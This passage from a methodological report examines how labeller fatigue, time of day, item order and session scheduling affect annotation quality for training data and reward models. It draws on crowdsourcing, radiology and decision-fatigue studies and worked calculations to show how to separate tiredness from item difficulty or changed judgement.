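Shuffling the items takes almost no effort. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on how collection methods affect labels, describes two effects of order. People rated a tweet as less hateful when it came after a more hateful one. They also became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as a task went on, which could be due to fatigue or practice.

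If everyone sees the items in the same order, these effects distort every label for an item in the same direction. A mild insult that always follows a vicious one gets too low a rating, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. If each labeller sees a different random order, the insult follows different items, so much of the contrast effect averages out.

Random order spreads drift evenly across items but doesn't remove it. Suppose the share of people who flag a borderline tweet falls from 50% at the start of a session to 44% at the end. In a fixed order, two equally offensive tweets could end up six points apart. In a random order both get about 47%, which is still lower than the figure for fresh labellers but makes the comparison between the tweets correct. Random order would also have prevented the error in the reward model that learned to score a friendly but wrong answer higher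 because labellers had left all the technical prompts until the end of their shifts.

Beck calls random order the best practice for many applications but notes a conflict with active learning, in which the model picks the items whose labels would help it most. A partial solution is to let the model choose a batch and then shuffle the items within it.

The layout of the questions can matter more than this slow drift. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people marked tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. They found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets when both questions were on one screen, 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The paper also concluded that the way labels are collected affects the performance of models trained on them. It cites survey research showing that question wording and order affect answers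 about opinions more than answers about facts, so preference comparisons may be especially sensitive to both.

Survey respondents also give false answers to save work, and Beck found something similar in labelling. People checking labels that they were told came from an AI system were less likely to correct them if flagging an error meant supplying the right value. Such a requirement could turn fatigue into state bias, because tired people who take the shortcut all agree with the suggested label. If agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort, shortcuts are more likely to produce random errors.

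For preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend filtering out greetings and other generic exchanges, asking separately about qualities such as accuracy, and offering an "unsure" option without penalising people who use it. A tired labeller could then skip a comparison instead of guessing. Beck is less certain about such options, since people may use them to avoid decisions that take thought.

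### Why repeated labels should come from different sessions

Developers often collect several labels for an item and take the majority. How much this helps depends on when people give the labels. Suppose that one session in five is bad, and that labels from a bad session have a reliability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. If three labels share a reliability q and err independently, their majority is right with probability

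q³ + 3q²(1 − q),

which is 97.2% in a good session and 64.8% in a bad one.

If all three labels come from the same session, or from three people on one exhausting shift, the majority is right 0.8 × 97.2% + 0.2 × 64.8% = 90.7% of the time. If they come from separate sessions that vary independently, each label is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so by the same formula the majority is right 93.1% of the time. Spreading the same number of labels across sessions removes about a quarter of the errors, from 9.3% to 6.9%.

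Separate sessions help because they spread the bad labels across more items. With shared sessions, a fifth of the items get three bad labels, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with separate sessions. When an item has only one bad label, two good ones can usually outvote it.

| Labels per item | All from one session | From separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 93.1% |
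| 5 | 93.0% | 96.8% |

Three labels from separate sessions are thus worth slightly more than five from a single session. The labels should also come from different people, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake in every session.

A trial tested this idea in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomised 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, so that the two readers used either the same order or opposite orders. A third reader or a group settled any disagreements.

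The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain (one extra cancer per 2,000 women) that the team designed the trial to detect. The readers also didn't disagree more often when they read in opposite orders, although they should have if one was catching what the other missed.

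The later finding that cancer detection didn't fall with time on task helps explain this. In the calculation above, spreading labels helps only because sessions differ. If every session had a reliability of 0.84, both arrangements would give 93.1%. The trial also varied attention only within a batch, and the median batch contained 35 women, about 40 minutes of work at the average reading speed. Only 16 of the 46 centres had software that hid the first reader's decision from the second. The trial is therefore strong evidence against reversing short batches for trained experts, but it leaves open whether collecting labels from different shifts or days would help.

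### Costs, and labels that nobody can schedule

Defenders of reweighting can object that prevention is expensive. Breaks like those in the meme project take up about a fifth of working time. If the developer pays for that time and people otherwise work at the same speed, each remaining label has to provide a quarter more information to make up for the lost ones. A labeller whose reliability is 0.83 without breaks would have to reach about 0.87 with them. None of the experiments on breaks in crowd work found an improvement in accuracy that could support a gain of that size. A developer might still choose the breaks for the labellers' sake.

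Repeated labels cost money too, and the studies that Beck reviews disagree about when they are worth it. One found that a single label per item is most efficient when labellers are good and several are better when they are poor. Another favoured new items over repeats when new items are cheap and labels are costly. A third favoured repeats instead, because disagreement between labellers is itself useful information. If the developer would buy repeats anyway, spreading them over several sessions adds only a delay, since an item isn't finished until the last session.

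Existing datasets are harder to correct because breaks can't improve labels that have already been collected, and hiring new labellers to redo a whole dataset may cost as much as the original work. If the old records include times and labeller IDs, modelling may be the only affordable correction. Developers can still pay rested people to relabel a random sample and check the correction against it.

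Developers can't schedule feedback from ordinary users. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down at 1 a.m. chose both the question and the hour, and will probably never see the same answer again. The developer can't shuffle users' questions across the day or ask people to come back when they're rested.

Neither prevention nor modelling can gain much if label quality hardly varies. The evidence on whether it varies is mixed. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that crowd workers' quality was extremely stable, while *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found longer runs of identical labels and lower agreement in later batches.

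### Where prevention and modelling work together

Weights can change which answer wins only when the labels for an item differ in reliability. Suppose the bad sessions are known exactly. If an item's three labels all came from one session, they get equal weights, so the majority still wins and accuracy stays at 90.7%. Knowing that the session was bad shows that the answer is doubtful but doesn't identify a better one. If the labels came from separate sessions, accuracy is 93.1% with equal weights and 94.2% with optimal weights, which let one good label overrule two bad ones. Spreading the labels across sessions therefore adds more accuracy than weighting them, and weighting helps only once they are spread.

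Randomly assigning items to sessions also makes it possible to estimate the model of context, because late labels then no longer tend to come from harder items. A developer can use the fitted model to plan later collection. If reliability stays level for three hours and then drops, the budget for breaks is best spent after the third hour. A different rater can relabel items in the morning if all their labels came from poor sessions.

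## How much does label quality vary with time of day and fatigue?

Studies of how label quality varies while people work often mix four things:

- the hour of the day, which affects alertness whatever a person has been doing
- time on task, or how long someone has worked since starting or since the last break
- the length of the campaign, which can bring boredom or a slow change in how people read the instructions
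- practice, which makes people faster and usually more accurate.

A labeller who reaches an item at 4 p.m. on her twentieth day is affected by all four, and her accuracy shows only their combined effect. If she starts the day at 90% accuracy, and practice during the shift adds 0.3 to her log-odds of being right while fatigue subtracts 0.3, her accuracy stays at 90% all day and a study would find no fatigue. Yet a break that removed the fatigue and kept the practice would raise her accuracy to 92%.

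### Crowd workers over weeks and months

Hata and colleagues studied long campaigns using nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk, where workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. They compared accuracy at the start and end of the time on the job for each worker who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

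| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Practice made people faster. Those who checked answers went from 4.5 seconds per judgement to under 3.4.

These figures are of little use for measuring tiredness within a day, because Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of all the tasks a worker ever did. One worker might reach the halfway point at nine in the morning and another at midnight, so fresh and tired hours average out at every point on the scale.

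The way accuracy was measured could also make a decline look smaller. In the checking task, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of three workers. If a worker's own vote was one of the three, and everyone's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, agreement with the majority would fall only from 91% to 84%. The measured decline would be about a third smaller than the real one, but a large decline would still show.

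Selection is a bigger problem, because when people whose accuracy is falling can leave, the average for those who remain stays high. In a follow-up experiment with gold items, Hata and colleagues required some workers to stay above 96% accuracy and others above 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group and stayed steady over time. But of the 267 people who faced the 96% threshold and could see their own rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Contractors on a fixed shift can't leave when they get tired, so their labels could show a decline that never appears on Mechanical Turk.

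Accuracy can also stay level while effort falls. The share of distinct word pairs in consecutive tasks dropped from 82% to 78% for image descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. The descriptions stayed correct but became more alike, and about 7% of their writers repeated stock phrases that would fit almost any image. Someone who compares chatbot answers could likewise settle on a quick rule, such as picking the longer answer, and still pass the gold items.

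Most workers' accuracy changed less over time than it differed between workers. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming that every worker had average accuracy gave an average error of 6.9 points.

A Chinese dataset seems to contradict this stability. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over about six months on a NetEase platform. The questions had three options, and many asked which gesture or face differed most from the others. In some sets of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 0.5.

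Sets differ in the skill they require, so a gap of this size needn't mean the worker changed. It can also arise by chance when a worker answers few questions in a set. A worker who is right 90% of the time and answers three questions in each set will get at most one right in about one set out of 36.

Wang and colleagues tested ZC, a method that gives each worker a single reliability. It inferred 95.3% of the answers correctly when applied to the whole dataset, 95.4% when applied separately to each type of task, and 96.7% when applied separately to each set, which workers usually finished within about a day. Task type therefore explains little of the gain from splitting the data by set. The rest could come from changes in the workers or from peculiarities of each set, and the gain was smaller for most other methods. The dataset includes the time of every label, so researchers could compare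 the same worker at different hours within one set, though Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

### Falling agreement in the Setswana campaign

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports the steepest decline among the labelling studies. Three students labelled 3,555 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement, measured by κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for random labelling), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, two students therefore gave the same label to 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. If every disagreement came from an independent error, each student's accuracy would have fallen from about 97% to about 80%.

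But lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean less accurate labels. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is often a matter of interpretation. If three people come to interpret the guidelines differently over two months, they will agree less even if none of them gets careless.

The paper's main finding is that agreement depended on how far apart in time the three students labelled a tweet.

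| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the drop in agreement from 0.98 to 0.80. People who label a tweet half an hour apart should be about as tired as people who label it within the same minute. Agreement then stays at 0.80 as the gap grows from minutes to hours, when differences in tiredness should start to matter. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute have to be working through the list at the same time and pace, perhaps sitting side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked, and if they did, the 0.98 partly reflects those conversations.

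The lower κ for gaps of more than a day is hard to separate from differences between batches. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. A batch of only tweets labelled more than a day apart should have a κ of about 0.65, close to the 0.64 of the fifth batch and the 0.60 of the seventh. Timing could therefore account for nearly all of the decline, but so could anything else that changed between March and May, including the end-of-term tests that coincided with the fifth batch. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate these causes.

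The paper also treats longer runs of identical labels as a sign of "autopilot" labelling. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. This increase is weak evidence of inattention, because a random sequence with the dataset's overall mix of labels would have runs averaging about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets than usual would have longer ones.

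### Sudden drops within a session

CIFAR-10H is a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat or truck. It records the order of the answers, so researchers can follow each worker through a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%). Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks, which are easy items with known answers.

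Some of these drops could be luck. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and someone with exactly that accuracy throughout would still score differently in the two halves. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(2 · 0.949 · 0.051/100) = 0.031,

or about three points. A drop of more than 10 points would happen to about one person in 2,000, so chance would produce about one among 2,571. Less accurate people fluctuate more. If a tenth of the workers were right 85% of the time and the rest 96%, the average would be the same but chance would produce about five large drops. Most of the 18 are therefore probably real, unless accuracy varied much more between people than this.

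These 18 workers still have little effect on the dataset. If each lost 30 points, average accuracy across all workers would fall by 0.2 points. Mou and colleagues don't report how many people improved by more than 10 points. If that number is also near 18, the drops are part of a general fluctuation in both directions and not evidence of fatigue.

The individual records don't look much like gradual tiring either. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images and then recovered completely. Giving up and being distracted are more natural explanations than fatigue. A reliability function that declines smoothly with hours worked would fit both workers badly, but a model that tracks each worker's recent errors could follow these changes. Mou and colleagues then used these curves to simulate experts to test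 a system that decides when to consult a person.

### Radiologists by hour and by position in the batch

Research on radiologists covers longer working days, and cancer screening readings can be checked against later diagnoses. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared the readings of 197 radiologists at different hours. Each read 60 mammograms, 20 abnormal and 40 normal, at conference workshops between 2013 and 2017, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon*.

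| Time of reading | Specificity (share of normal cases correctly cleared) |
|---|---|
| 8–10 a.m. | 82.7% |
| 10 a.m.–12 p.m. | 71.7% |
| 2–4 p.m. | 81.4% |
| 4–6 p.m. | 74.0% |

The largest difference in specificity, 11 points, amounts to four or five of the 40 normal cases. Specificity fell, recovered and fell again, which isn't what fatigue building up through the day would produce. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers ruled out fatigue because the sessions were much shorter than a working day. They suggested instead that radiologists' threshold for calling something cancer changes. In the late morning, radiologists raised more false alarms and found slightly more lesions, although the second increase wasn't statistically significant. A lower threshold would have both effects without making anyone worse at telling cancers from normal tissue. The study's combined measure of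 accuracy didn't vary significantly with the hour (p = 0.120).

The evidence for any effect is modest. A conference paper on the same data, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), reports 197 readings, so each radiologist seems to have contributed one. The study would then be comparing different people at different hours, and those who read at 8 a.m. may differ from those who read at 11. The researchers tested three outcomes, and only specificity varied significantly, with p = 0.027. Multiplying by three to correct for the number of tests gives 0.08. When Mou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that experts drift, they report the fall between early and late morning but omit the afternoon recovery.

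#### Time on task in breast screening

Screening records are better suited to studying time on task. In the English data, where cancer detection stayed level over runs of up to 200 cases, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that every five extra cases since the last break multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a factor of 0.92 (0.79 to 1.03). A reader who starts by detecting 81% of cancers would end at about 80%, with an interval from 77% to 82%, so even records from a million women don't rule out a decline of a few percentage points.

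The randomised trial in which pairs of readers took batches in the same or opposite orders is less informative about fatigue than its size suggests. Suppose each reader's sensitivity falls steadily by D between the first and last case of a batch, and the pair misses a cancer only if both readers miss it. Reversing one reader's order then reduces the share of cancers that the pair misses by D²/6. A 20-point fall in sensitivity (D = 0.20) would be alarming, but with the order reversed, the pair would find only 0.7% more of the cancers, or about one more per 14,000 women. The confidence interval that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported includes gains as large as one more per 2,500 women, so it can't rule out a 20-point fall, or even a 40-point one. Detection rates at different positions in the batch are more direct evidence, and in the summary quoted by HealthManagement (2016), the researchers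 found no sign that these rates fell with time on task.

The rate at which readers recall women for further tests changes during a batch. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) studied seven readers and found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway, adjusted for time of day and weekday, and found that both true and false positives became less common later in a batch. This would happen if readers became less willing to recall anyone. In England, by contrast, false positives fell without a measurable drop in cancers detected, which looks more like improvement.

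RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study of American radiologists in which the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day. The study covered 97,671 mammograms read by 18 radiologists, according to The Hospitalist. In other sets of records, recalls fell later in the batch, so a learner given only the clock time, or only the batch position, could attribute one effect to the other.

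These shifts in threshold are state bias, not random error. A model with separate sensitivity and specificity for each time of day would therefore describe them better than weighting all afternoon labels less.

#### Errors at night

The clearest rise in errors is in the reading of CT scans. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports on 10,090 body scans that 32 fellows (radiologists in advanced training) read outside normal working hours between 2014 and 2018. The researchers counted a discrepancy in a reading as an error when it affected the patient's later care.

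| Shift | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Night | 2.5% | 3.7% |

This layout partly separates the effect of the hour from that of time on task. Errors rose from the first half to the second half of both shifts, and were more common at night in both halves. Readers starting a night shift made about as many errors as readers finishing a day shift. About three in ten readers didn't have a higher error rate at night. However, scans weren't randomly assigned to hours, and patients scanned at 3 a.m. may be sicker and harder to diagnose.

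Other hospital studies have found much smaller effects. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, examined 35,004 readings and found that the average suspicion score rose by 0.005 per hour, or 0.05 on a five-point scale over a ten-hour day. The effect is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it would rarely change a reading. Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, found no significant overall increase in errors during evening or night shifts, although residents made more errors at night. They link the 18% of missed diagnoses that occurred between 3 and 5 p.m. to fatigue, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all readings was done in those two hours.

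### Parole hearings and medical advice lines

The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. If labellers changed this much between breaks, the time since the last break would often affect a label more than the item itself.

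Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled for legal representation.

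Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, gives a second explanation that doesn't involve tiredness. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting long cases just before a break will mostly issue refusals at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a drop of similar size even if the judge's standards never changed. We therefore can't tell from the original study how much of the fall, if any, came from the judges' condition.

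The same could happen with labels. If labelers put off long technical pairs until after a break, the last labels before the break would come mostly from short, easy pairs.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied the judgements of staff on a national medical advice line, where schedules made some of the variation in fatigue close to random. They expected tired staff to fall back on their own usual judgement more often and to rate cases as more urgent, but found neither effect. In every main test, the data were over 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect (a Bayes factor above 22).

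This is strong evidence against a large, general drift towards default answers, and the design handles case order better than the parole study did. The researchers allowed that weaker or setting-specific effects might exist. They measured changes in judgement, not errors, so staff could have made more mistakes of varied kinds without becoming more predictable or cautious.

### The range of effects

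The studies use different measures, but several can be compared by the change in the log-odds of a right answer. A learner also sets vote weights on the log-odds scale. For the example labeller, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 73% in six hours, the log-odds fell by 1.2.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers checking answers, first tasks to last | 88.1% → 89.0% | +0.1 |
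| Crowd workers writing questions, first tasks to last | 88.4% → 87.5% | −0.1 |
| Cancer detection over 200 mammograms | about 81% → 80% | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) |
| Crowd workers describing images, first tasks to last | 97.9% → 96.6% | −0.5 |
| CT scans, first to second half of a night shift | 97.5% → 96.3% | −0.4 |
| CT scans, first to second half of a day shift | 98.9% → 97.4% | −0.9 |
| CT scans, start of the day shift to end of the night shift | 98.9% → 96.3% | −1.2 |

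For the average person on a task with a right answer, the effect therefore plausibly ranges from no change to a loss of about 1. The upper end rests on a single study of trainees, which compared different scans at different hours and did not separate the effect of working at night from that of a long shift. The Setswana figures would imply a loss of nearly 2, but only if every disagreement was a mistake. The CIFAR-10H records show that a few individuals change far more, usually too abruptly to be predicted from the time of day.

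Knowing when a label was given quickly becomes less useful as the effect of fatigue gets smaller. For the example labeller, who lost 1.2, using separate rates for fresh and tired labels gave about 10% more information. With a loss of 0.9 the gain would be about 5%, and with 0.4 it would be less than 1%.

There is no similar range for preference comparisons. None of the four labelling studies used them or compared accuracy at different hours of the day. The CT figures allow only a rough guess. The log-odds of a correct reading fell from 4.5 at the start of the day shift to 3.3 at the end of the night shift, a drop of a little over a quarter. If choice precision (β) fell in the same proportion, from 1 to about 0.72, a labeller would choose an answer worth 2 more points 81% of the time instead of 88%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of rested and tired labels would estimate that 2-point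 gap at 1.7, compared with 1.1 if β fell to 0.25. This guess covers only random error, because accuracy measurements wouldn't reveal a change in what tired labellers prefer.

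## What data can tell a tired labeller from a hard item or a changed preference?

A labeller whose answers seem to get worse in the evening may be tired, but the evening items may also be harder, or her preferences may have changed. Most people make mistakes on a hard item, whatever the hour. A tired labeller gets items wrong in the evening that she would get right when rested. If her preferences have changed, her evening answers will be consistent with one another but not with her morning ones. To see any of these patterns, a developer needs more than one label for some items, given at different times.

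Ordinary logs can even show a decline that never happened. In this example, a labeller gets 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones right at every hour, but most of the hard items reach her in the evening:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 760 of 800 right (95%) | 285 of 300 right (95%) |
| Hard items | 150 of 200 right (75%) | 525 of 700 right (75%) |
| All items | 910 of 1,000 right (91%) | 810 of 1,000 right (81%) |

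Her accuracy seems to fall by ten points, but it stays the same for each kind of item. The apparent fall is 0.86 on the log-odds scale, about as large as the one during day shifts in the CT study, where nobody assigned scans to hours at random. A learner that ignored difficulty would wrongly cut the weight of her evening labels by more than a third.

To hold difficulty fixed, we need to know which items are hard, and we can't learn that from tired people's labels alone. Detailed routing logs, which record how the system assigned items, would at least show whether hard ones tended to arrive late, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often lack them.

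Different people may also work at different hours. If a labeller who is right 95% of the time works days and one who is right 85% of the time works nights, accuracy is ten points lower at night even though neither labeller has changed. Comparing each labeller's daytime accuracy with her own accuracy at night avoids this problem, provided she works at both times.

When labellers quit because their accuracy is falling, their departure hides the decline. This may have happened among the Mechanical Turk workers, who could leave at that point. Developers can avoid this by fixing the length of shifts in advance.

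Guidelines can change during a campaign too. If a developer narrows the definition of abuse in the same week that evening shifts begin, day and evening labels will differ for reasons unrelated to the hour. Storing the guideline version with each label makes it possible to compare labels made under the same guidelines.

### Randomising items, hours and people

Shuffling the items rules out difficulty as the cause of a difference between early and late labels. The cause could still be tiredness, practice or a gradual change in how the labeller interprets the guidelines.

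Randomising when people start work helps separate the effect of time of day from that of time on task. At 2 p.m., people who began at 8 a.m. have worked for six hours and those who began at noon have worked for two. If both groups are equally accurate at 2 p.m., but people two hours into their shifts differ in accuracy between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., time of day matters more than time on task.

Collecting several labels for an item at different hours keeps the item fixed, but the morning and evening labellers may differ in ability. A crossover design deals with this by having everyone work at both times. One group labels set A in the morning and set B in the evening, and another group does the reverse. Suppose that set B costs ten points of accuracy, being in the second group costs five, and working in the evening costs five:

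| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Set A: 90% | Set B: 75% |
| Second group | Set B: 75% | Set A: 80% |
| Average | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Taken alone, the first group seems to lose 15 points in the evening, and the second seems to gain five. The averages give the correct loss of five, because each set and each group appears once in each column.

Detecting the effects of practice across a whole campaign requires comparing labels over a longer period. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people learning to recognise social influence techniques labelled the same texts before and after the main campaign. This design measures how much each person's labels changed and whether people came to agree more. It can show that a slow trend comes from experience, but not whether someone was tired on a particular evening.

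### How many gold items a developer needs

Gold items measure accuracy directly. They should appear at random times, since a batch at the start of each shift would test only rested labellers. They should also look like ordinary items, because tired labellers may otherwise concentrate on the test and relax afterwards.

The number of gold items needed in each of two contexts is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

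where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two contexts. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85,

n = 7.85 · (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025 ≈ 680.

For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, the same formula gives about 200.

These numbers are large for one person. If she gives 400 labels a day, half in each context, and one in 20 is a gold item, she supplies ten gold items per context per day. Detecting the five-point fall would take 68 working days, and detecting the ten-point fall would take 20. She would probably also become more skilled over three months, so the developer would have to spread both contexts evenly across the period.

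Estimating how one person's reliability changes through the day is even harder. If a labeller's true accuracy were 90% all day and she answered 50 gold items in each of eight hours, each hourly figure would have a standard error of 4.2 points, and her best and worst hours would typically differ by about 12 points. A dip at 3 p.m. is therefore more likely to be chance than a real afternoon slump.

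Fifty people can label 680 gold items in each context by doing about 14 each. That is enough to estimate the average fall in accuracy, and differences in ability largely cancel out if everyone works in both contexts. But 14 items per context are too few to estimate one person's fall reliably, so a developer should fit individual curves only with partial pooling.

### Repeat items and self-agreement

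Most preference comparisons have no known answer, so a developer has to compare a labeller's answers with each other. Showing her the same item twice measures how consistently she answers, which researchers call intra-annotator agreement. Papers on language data rarely report it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation.

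They then ran an experiment with four tasks, such as marking offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they chose 50 items on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Sixteen people labelled every item twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. Two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. An earlier experiment on hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

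For the offensive language task, which had two possible labels, self-agreement was 74.4%, about what we would expect if each answer matched the person's settled view 85% of the time. Self-agreement should be higher on typical items than on these contested ones. Of the 30 people who started the study, 14 dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

Self-agreement can be much higher on other material. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes an expert who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which reuse stock phrases. When the same phrase recurred weeks or months later, the expert assigned the same parts of speech 99.3% of the time and linked every word to the same governing word. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to mark consistently. Interpreting a labeller's self-agreement score therefore requires knowing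 which items she repeated.

#### Combining self-agreement with agreement between people

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using both kinds of agreement to work out why labels vary. The table shows how they interpret each combination and what share of the items in their experiment fell into it.

| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is consistent | Different but settled views (14.5%) | Straightforward item (40.0%) |
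| Each person is inconsistent | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9.0%) |

Their own test didn't support this interpretation. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). The researchers also found the sorting difficult, and on one task they agreed barely more often than chance. With only 16 pairs of repeated labels per item, chance alone would spread the items' self-agreement scores by about 11 points. The observed spread was 16, so many items may be in the wrong cell.

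Abercrombie and colleagues expected few cases in which people agree with one another but not with themselves. A state bias shared by a whole workforce would be such a case. If everyone prefers the thorough answer in a morning round of labelling and the short one in an evening round, they all agree in each round but contradict their own earlier choices in the second.

A single reliability score can hide this difference. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines a labeller's self-agreement with her average agreement with others, using a weight the developer chooses. With equal weights, someone with 0.9 self-agreement and 0.6 agreement with others scores 0.75, and so does someone with the two figures reversed. The first person may have an unusual but settled view, while the second may have changed her judgement along with the other labellers.

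#### Repeats within and between contexts

Repeat items can separate random errors from changed judgement if the developer collects three kinds of pairs. The table shows the expected self-agreement on items with two possible answers in three cases:

- *more random errors*: the labeller follows her considered judgement 90% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening
- *changed judgement*: she follows her current judgement 90% of the time at both hours, but it is different in the evening for one item in five
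- *hard items*: she is right 70% of the time at any hour.

| When she gave the two labels | More random errors | Changed judgement | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the morning | 82% | 82% | 58% |
| Both in the evening | 68% | 82% | 58% |
| One at each time | 74% | 69% | 58% |

The figure for mixed pairs lies between those for morning and evening pairs if the errors are random, and below both if the labeller's judgement has changed. A developer who collected only mixed pairs would have trouble telling 74% from 69%, but evening pairs make it obvious which explanation is right. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing 68% from 82% takes about 150 morning pairs and 150 evening pairs.

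The time between the two labels has to be the same for all three kinds of pair. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that varied this interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, self-agreement fell as the interval grew. If morning pairs were a day apart and mixed pairs a month apart, the mixed pairs would agree less even if the time of day had no effect. Very short intervals are also a problem because people may remember their first answer.

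The direction of a labeller's changes matters as well as their number. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's causal function, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. The labels followed much the same sequence, but each function started one step earlier or later than before. In a self-agreement percentage, these changes would count as unrelated errors. The study covers only one reader and doesn't connect the changes to tiredness, but it shows that inconsistency can have a pattern.

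A developer can look for a consistent shift in pairs that contain one thorough and one short answer. Suppose rested people choose each kind equally often, and a labeller's morning and evening choices differ on 100 of these pairs. If the changes are random, about 50 should go from thorough to short, and the number should nearly always be between 40 and 60. If 80 go that way, her judgement has probably shifted.

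#### Reviewing evening labels in the morning

A labeller can also review her evening labels after a night's rest. The review needs to include morning labels for comparison, because she will change some answers whatever time of day she gave them. In the example with more random errors, she would reverse 26% of her evening labels and 18% of her morning ones. A developer who checked only the evening labels would attribute all 26% to tiredness, which accounts for only 8 percentage points.

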